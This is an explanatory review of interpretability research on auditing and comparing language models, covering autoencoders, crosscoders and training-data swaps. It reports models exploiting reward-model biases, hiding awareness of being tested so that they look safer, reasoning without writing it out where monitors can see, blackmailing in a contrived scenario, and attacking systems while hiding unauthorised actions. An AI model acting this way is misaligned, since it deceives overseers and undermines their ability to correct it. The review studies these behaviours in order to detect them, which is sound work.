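Some agents had a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with this tool found the cause in 12% to 15% of audits without access to the training data. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that mentioned "known reward model biases".

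The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. Agents could find those through conversation alone, but the descriptions helped them see what the habits had in common. SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help. They had a latent for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

Even the better agents failed in at least 85% of audits, although two choices in the test design made success easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When an autoencoder was trained on a later layer, its output included particular biases but not the underlying idea, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rubric to credit evidence from inside the model, which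 a chat-only agent can't supply.

Agents that could search the pretraining text often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they spent most of their time searching that later data.

This test didn't compare two models, since the autoencoder reads one model at a time. It also didn't include a harmless model, so it couldn't measure how often an agent reports a hidden motive where none exists. Such errors are a real risk because the descriptions often contain false details, although a claim that recurs at several token positions is more likely to be true.

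The same tool has produced internal evidence with no matching behaviour in a released model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its activations mentioned an evaluation in 16% of cases, but its written text never did. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

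The low rate in ordinary conversations is a demanding null comparison, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Even a 0.1% error rate per description would have flagged about 5% of transcripts. Ordinary conversations also differ from benchmarks in subject and format, which could explain the gap in rates. That explanation is less likely because when the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one.

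*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base using the model's own neurons instead of a trained dictionary. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. An auditor can therefore describe a neuron by the texts that activate it and the words its vector makes more likely. The two models have the same set of neurons, so the comparison also avoids the problem of SAE latents changing with each retraining.

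They applied the method to models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and report that it helps an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining, which supports the common view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing abilities, at least in model organisms.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A behavioural comparison would correctly show that such a model answers fewer questions, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model no longer contained the facts.

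Internal evidence may be becoming more important relative to behavioural evidence as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, reading their text will catch fewer problems.

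### Two ways of reading the same answers

In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues published a comparison of two methods that both use only the written answers of the models under comparison. One method uses an SAE, but the SAE belongs to a third model, so the study does not compare internal with behavioural evidence.

The researchers took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had each model answer every prompt once. In the method based on a language model (LLM), Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model gives shorter answers. Each hypothesis names the model that most of the differences in its group name, and the researchers drop any group in which fewer than 65% agree on the model.

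The SAE method has Llama 3.3 70B read every prompt and answer, and records which latents in Llama's SAE are active on the answer. It selects the latents that are active in many more of one model's answers than the other's, and Gemini turns them into 40 hypotheses. If the two models wrote identical answers, Llama's activations would be identical, no matter how much the models differed internally. The comparison therefore doesn't test crosscoders or any other method that reads the models' own activations.

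Gemini also judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, it saw both answers in random order and decided which one fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. Kempf and colleagues used five measures:

- Frequency is the share of prompts for which the judge chose one of the answers.
- Accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the model named in the hypothesis. Guessing would give 50%.
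- Acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts.
- Interestingness and abstraction level are ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models.

Earlier work combined the first two measures into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1. So does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, although an auditor would treat the two very differently.

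The researchers compared three pairs of models. One was Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice, and another was Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is female. The third was the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. The main average scores were:

| Measure | LLM method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | Above 87% | Above 87% |
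| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction level, across the three pairs | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |
| Acceptance rate | Usually higher | Usually lower |

The two methods differ most clearly in how abstract their findings are. For the Gemini models, the LLM method reported that the preview uses tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up such tables. The other differences between the methods are less certain. The SAE method produced only 15 hypotheses for Gemma, and the confidence intervals were calculated as if hypotheses were independent, although several often describe the same difference and all depend on the same 500 prompts.

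Both methods found the harmful advice in the Qwen model. The LLM method's hypothesis about it was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Only the LLM method reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. For the Gemini models, the researchers confirmed two of the findings by counting. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%.

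Neither method found Gemma's trained assumption that the user is female. They found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The assumption did appear when the researchers asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal it. When both models answered each of these prompts 200 times, fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, and the fine-tuned model made the assumption no more often than the base model. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

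The prompts had not brought out the behaviour, so a better way of reading the answers would not have helped. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

Another method tested uses output probabilities. It finds the points in an answer where the two Gemini models' next-token probabilities differ most, generates 20 continuations from each model at those points, and uses a language model to describe the differences. These were mostly in formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation. More detailed access to the outputs did not produce more informative descriptions.

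The SAE method came from Nick Jiang and colleagues, who had used it in 2025 to compare Grok 4 with other leading models on 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They found that Grok 4 was unusually careful to clarify ambiguities and state its assumptions. In one example, a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok 4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket before, and gave an answer for each reading of the question.

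In that study, the SAE method found larger differences than an LLM method did, and it processed 3.5 million tokens for the leading models, while the LLM method processed 25.3 million. When Kempf and colleagues improved the LLM method and scored frequency and accuracy separately, the SAE method's overall advantage disappeared. Its lower token use may still matter in large comparisons, because an auditor can save the latent activations and reuse them.

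### What a direct trial would need

No published study appears to have run a crosscoder and a behavioural method on the same two models and scored both methods in the same way. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one score for weights, activations and output probabilities, but included neither crosscoders nor methods that read written answers. Kassem and colleagues compared crosscoders only with other methods that use activations. Pope and colleagues used only written answers.

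A direct trial would need planted changes, so that both methods have the same right answers to find. The choice of changes could decide which method does better, because a behavioural method should do well if most of them affect the style of every answer and badly if they resemble Gemma's assumption about gender. The trial should therefore include common behaviours, behaviours limited to certain contexts and behaviours with a rare trigger. Mixing in unrelated training data would make the changes harder to detect, and each changed model would need a matched harmless control.

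The crosscoder should use BatchTopK, with latent scaling as a check, to avoid the false "model-specific" latents that Dumas and colleagues describe. Both methods should use the same prompts, chat template and total compute, including the compute used to train the crosscoder, and neither should have access to the fine-tuning data. A third group of auditors, given both kinds of evidence, would show whether auditors find more with both than with either alone.

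The results also have to be in a common form, since a crosscoder produces latents and a behavioural method produces sentences. The same language model could turn each method's evidence into, say, five statements about what the fine-tuned model does and when. Graders who don't know which method produced a statement would compare it with the planted change. Accuracy on ordinary prompts would be a poor main score, because it gives no credit for a true statement about behaviour those prompts never trigger.

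Such a trial would have to be much larger than existing ones. Suppose the crosscoder finds 60% of planted changes, the behavioural method finds 40%, and their successes are independent. The crosscoder alone would then find 36% of the changes, and the behavioural method alone would find 16%. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 100 different changes, by the standard formula for paired yes-or-no results. The agent test of the Activation Difference Lens used 12. To show with 95% confidence that a method's false alarm rate is below 5%, the trial would also need to run the method on at least 59 independent harmless models without a false alarm.

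## What comparisons of released models have found

Researchers comparing two released models can check a reported difference, for instance by steering, but they cannot count the differences they missed. If they check only the reports that look interesting, they also can't estimate what share of the reported differences are false.

Released models also tend to differ in many ways at once. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B differ in developer, training text, tokenizer and chat training. Comparing only these two models can't separate the effects of these factors, so even a real difference between the models is weak evidence about its cause.

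### A crosscoder for unrelated models

Until February 2026, published crosscoder studies had compared only base models with their fine-tuned versions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek trained the latter, a small model, on reasoning generated by its much larger R1.

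A crosscoder needs activations from both models for the same text, but different models split text into different tokens. One may have a single token for "1989" where the other has "198" and "9". The researchers widened the window of tokens in each model until both windows contained the same text, then used the activation at the last token of each. This worked for about 99% of 1,000 sampled texts. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as emoji or curved quotation marks.

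The two models' activations also differ in length, so the researchers rescaled both sets to the same median length, √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions in each model's activations. For GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, with 2,880 and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 59. They also excluded any activation longer than twice the median. Some of Qwen's activations were ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text.

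They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. It used BatchTopK with 131,072 latents, divided into three groups. Each model had 6,554 latents reserved for it, and the other 117,964 were shared. The crosscoder reconstructs model A's activations as

ĥ^A = Σ_{j in shared} f_j d_j^A + Σ_{j in A only} f_j d_j^A,

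and does the same for model B with B's reserved latents. A latent reserved for A has no direction in B.

Claude Opus 4.1 then described each latent based on the texts that activated it most, and flagged any that seemed related to concerns such as censorship, bias or deception. This took about 500,000 queries per comparison. The researchers examined the flagged latents and steered with the promising ones.

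### Political and copyright latents

The main latents they confirmed were:

| Latent | Reserved for | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Qwen, and a similar one for the DeepSeek model | Highly pro-government statements | More truthful answers about Tiananmen Square, which Qwen normally refuses to discuss |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Assertions of American superiority | No clear effect |
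| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts to reproduce song lyrics, mostly inaccurately |

Claude rated answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength for the two political latents. Steering changed the ratings strongly in the model with the latent and hardly at all in the other model. When asked about other countries, the steered models still wrote about the CCP or American superiority, so the latents do not represent propaganda or national pride in general.

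Suppressing a latent is more informative than amplifying it. Amplifying any direction related to Chinese politics might make a model produce official slogans, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. But if suppressing a latent removes a refusal, as it did for the CCP and copyright latents, the model was probably relying on it. The experiments show that the American exceptionalism direction can produce such claims, but not that it influences Llama's ordinary answers.

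Anthropic describes the CCP latent as an "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss, but the copyright latent is a better example. The researchers had expected to find political latents, because earlier work had shown that a DeepSeek model refused to discuss topics sensitive to the CCP, but they did not know about the copyright difference beforehand.

The second CCP latent is only a partial replication. DeepSeek built its small model on Qwen3-8B's pretrained base, so both models could have inherited the latent from the same pretraining. Comparing several separately pretrained models from each country would better test whether the difference is typical of Chinese and American models.

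### Whether reserved space creates exclusive latents

The researchers set the number of exclusive latents in this design in advance, so that number is not a finding. Even with two identical models, the crosscoder would have reserved 6,554 latents for each, and an extra loss term pushes inactive latents back into use. Any concept in those reserved latents would then be a false difference.

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this problem in a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. Their crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two alternatives, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts in reserved latents. They think the extra false positives are worth accepting in a safety audit, because an auditor can test and discard a false lead but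 can't investigate a difference the method missed.

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate each latent's direction, then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The political and copyright latents all scored 5, the maximum.

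Among latents with clear steering effects, those from the reserved groups scored 5 more often than the most model-specific latents of a standard crosscoder. This is evidence that reserving space finds latents that are harder to translate, but a latent can also score 5 because the translation failed. In one example with the top score, the original direction made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen presumably has a concept of islands, so the score does not show that the concept is missing.

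Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive latent is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model. The other model may still represent the same concept in another way. They also say that most of their exclusive latents do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

Some latents reappeared more consistently than others when the Llama–Qwen crosscoder was retrained. It was trained three times with 5% of the latents reserved for each model, and once each with 1% and 3%. The CCP latent appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four. Narrower latents, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. These runs show how much the results depend on the dictionary, but all five compared the same two models.

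Anthropic suggests that this method might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o if OpenAI had compared the update with the previous version, but the evidence for using it this way is weak. In preliminary experiments comparing base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the mirrored latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described, and they say their method can struggle with such comparisons. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

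### A 32.8% rise from one extra latent

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) investigated why Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO was rated higher on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) than Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's chat model. The SimPO version is Gemma-2-9b-it trained further with SimPO, which, like DPO, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The researchers first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder directly on the chat model and its SimPO version, and found no latents specific to either. They suggest that SimPO mostly adjusts existing preferences and does not create new representations. They then compared each model separately with the base model, Gemma-2-9b-pt. After checking the latents with latent scaling, they found 113 specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these into categories based on the texts that activated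 them, and the researchers compared each category's share in the two lists.

The safety category accounted for 16.07% of the chat model's latents and 21.35% of the SimPO version's, which the paper reports as a rise of 32.8%. The published percentages match whole numbers of latents out of totals of 112 and 89:

| Category | Chat model | SimPO version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
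| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The number of safety latents rose only from 18 to 19, so most of the 32.8% increase in their share comes from the second list being shorter (89 latents, down from 112). A standard test of the difference between the two shares gives a p-value of about 0.34. None of the other changes in the table would pass the 0.05 threshold either, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

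That test is also too lenient, because the two lists come from separately trained crosscoders, whose latents vary from run to run. A suitable null would come from training the crosscoder for the chat model and the text predictor twice with different seeds, sorting both lists of latents, and measuring how much the shares change. Without that baseline, the 32.8% cannot be attributed to SimPO.

A larger share of safety latents does not mean that a model is safer, because a latent that is active on requests for sexual content could represent the topic, a refusal or neither. The latent counts also do not consistently match the LMArena ratings. The chat model had seven latents for code and the SimPO version had four, but the SimPO version's coding rating was 19 points higher, or 6 points higher after an adjustment for style. Its mathematics rating was 10 points higher before the adjustment and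 12 points lower after it.

Boughorbel and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of the model trained with DPO and found that the share of latents related to safety fell from 16.07% to 14.68%, or from 18 latents to 16. They interpret this as a difference between the two training methods, but chance could easily explain a change of two latents. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish that the latents cause differences in performance.

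### Swapping training ingredients between Gemini and Olmo

Two studies that Google DeepMind published in 2026 test causes more directly, by changing part of the training and training the model again. To identify which stage of training matters, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining. The two kinds scored about the same on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating at coding and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested).

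The study concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT, but cautions that this may not apply to other models. It also used an automatic judge to look for bad behaviour in answers to 50,000 user prompts, and reports that many of the judge's detections were probably false. False detections can make models' scores look similar even when their true rates differ. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers, true rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, a threefold difference, would look like about 2.1% and 2.3%.

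Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) investigates where three traits in Gemini 3 Flash came from. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, used blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, did not show these traits after its own SFT, though it may have been too weak to come up with blackmail.

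The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, varying only which model wrote the responses. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro but largely disappeared with Olmo's original responses, which came from two other models. Responses from two further models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave similar results to Olmo's. Since the base model and the prompts were the same, the responses must have caused most of the difference. The distress has a different source, because it declined when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the responses.

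The next experiments changed only some of the responses. For date confusion, the researchers selected the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date:

| Responses used in training | Date confusion |
|---|---|
| Gemini's for the date prompts, Olmo's for the rest | Present |
| Olmo's for the date prompts, Gemini's for the rest | Absent |
| Date prompts removed, Gemini's for the rest | Almost as common as with all of Gemini's responses |

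Blackmail followed the same pattern on 540 prompts that led to role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a scenario.

Filtering can fail, as in the last row of the table, because it removes the obvious examples without teaching the model an alternative, and the other Gemini responses apparently carry enough of the trait for the model to learn it anyway. Replacing the obvious examples gives the model something different to learn. An auditor who saw only the filtering result might have wrongly concluded that the date prompts had nothing to do with the trait.

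The swaps don't show which property of the responses matters, since responses from two models also differ in style and reasoning. The study describes one training run for each mixture. That is enough to support the large effect of changing all 10,000 responses, especially as results from three other sources agreed, but it is weaker support for smaller effects. For example, blackmail increased when Gemini's responses were used on just 89 prompts where one of the models had refused, but the blackmail scores were noisy.

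A follow-up, *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, scores each of 25,000 SFT examples for how much it is likely to contribute to a behaviour, removes the highest-scoring ones and retrains the model. As a control, it compares the result with removing the same kind of data at random, which shows how much of the effect comes from training on fewer examples.

### Tracing a safety regression to preference pairs

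Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can run experiments of this kind too. The interpretability company Goodfire examined Dolci, the set of preferred and rejected responses that Ai2 used in Olmo 3's preference training. Its paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), used SAE latents to test which concepts were more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. Before any training takes place, an auditor can use these concepts to predict what the model will learn.

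Statistical significance is a weak filter for data on this scale. With 200,000 pairs, a latent that is active in 10.3% of preferred responses and 10.0% of rejected ones would be more than three standard errors from no difference. The size of a difference therefore matters more than its significance, as with DESeq2's minimum fold change.

The method can also change what the model learns. If s(x, y) measures how strongly a response y to prompt x expresses an unwanted concept, the new reward is

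r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 2 and a concept score of 1, and the rejected response has a reward of 1 and a concept score of 0. With λ at 1, both have a corrected reward of 1, so training no longer favours the response with the concept.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested this and three other corrections on habits they had taught Llama 3.1 8B, such as overconfidence, excessive cheerfulness and mentioning goblins in its answers. They taught these habits by altering 5% of the prompts in two stages of the model's training. The corrections substantially reduced the habits, although removing individual tokens from the training data was less reliable for diffuse traits.

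Preference training improved Olmo 3's general abilities but unintentionally made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of this regression to training pairs in which the preferred response complied with the request and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers then tested targeted changes to the training.

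The method also found that preference training had made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The change is harmless, but it shows that the method can find behaviours nobody thought to test for.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a similar problem in the older OLMo 2, which developed a harmful behaviour during DPO. The researchers ranked the training pairs by how much each had likely contributed to the behaviour, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected labels. They reran DPO from the same checkpoint and compared the resulting model with one retrained on the unmodified data. Ranking with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, reduced harmful responses more than ranking by gradients or a language model's judgement.

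Removing data therefore worked better in Goodfire's experiment than in Google DeepMind's. One possible reason is that a preference pair rewards one response over another, so removing a harmful pair also removes an explicit reward for the behaviour. Another is that Goodfire removed far more examples. The test used 120 prompts. With one answer per prompt, a harmful rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences between ranking methods could be due to chance.

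### Evaluation awareness in system cards

Developers have also used internal comparisons on their own models before release. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to track how evaluation awareness emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described in the model's 2025 system card (the testing and safety report published with a new model).

This matters because evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the test scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of the ones it does recognise. If it recognises none of the scenarios early in training, half of them later and all of them at the end, its misalignment score falls from 8% to 4% to zero, even though its behaviour outside tests has not improved. Someone comparing only the test behaviour of successive checkpoints would wrongly conclude that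 the model had become safer.

Researchers can use steering to check whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its score. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, reports that subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness from Sonnet 4.5's activations raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8%. The original 0% was therefore not a reliable estimate of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test. The 8% isn't necessarily the true rate either, since subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size might also raise the score.

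Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 during an audit that also took place before release. Reading one model at a time doesn't show which stage of training produced the awareness.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since directed their interpretability research towards practical uses of this kind. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that the Google DeepMind team had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but objects that the plan does not explain how researchers would notice if a test task no longer represented the intended safety problem.

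In December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned reasoning that models do not write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The work has become more urgent because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorised actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing internally when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Tracing such behaviour back to training would also require experiments like those on Gemini and Olmo. A developer can run these on its own models because it has the data and the checkpoints.
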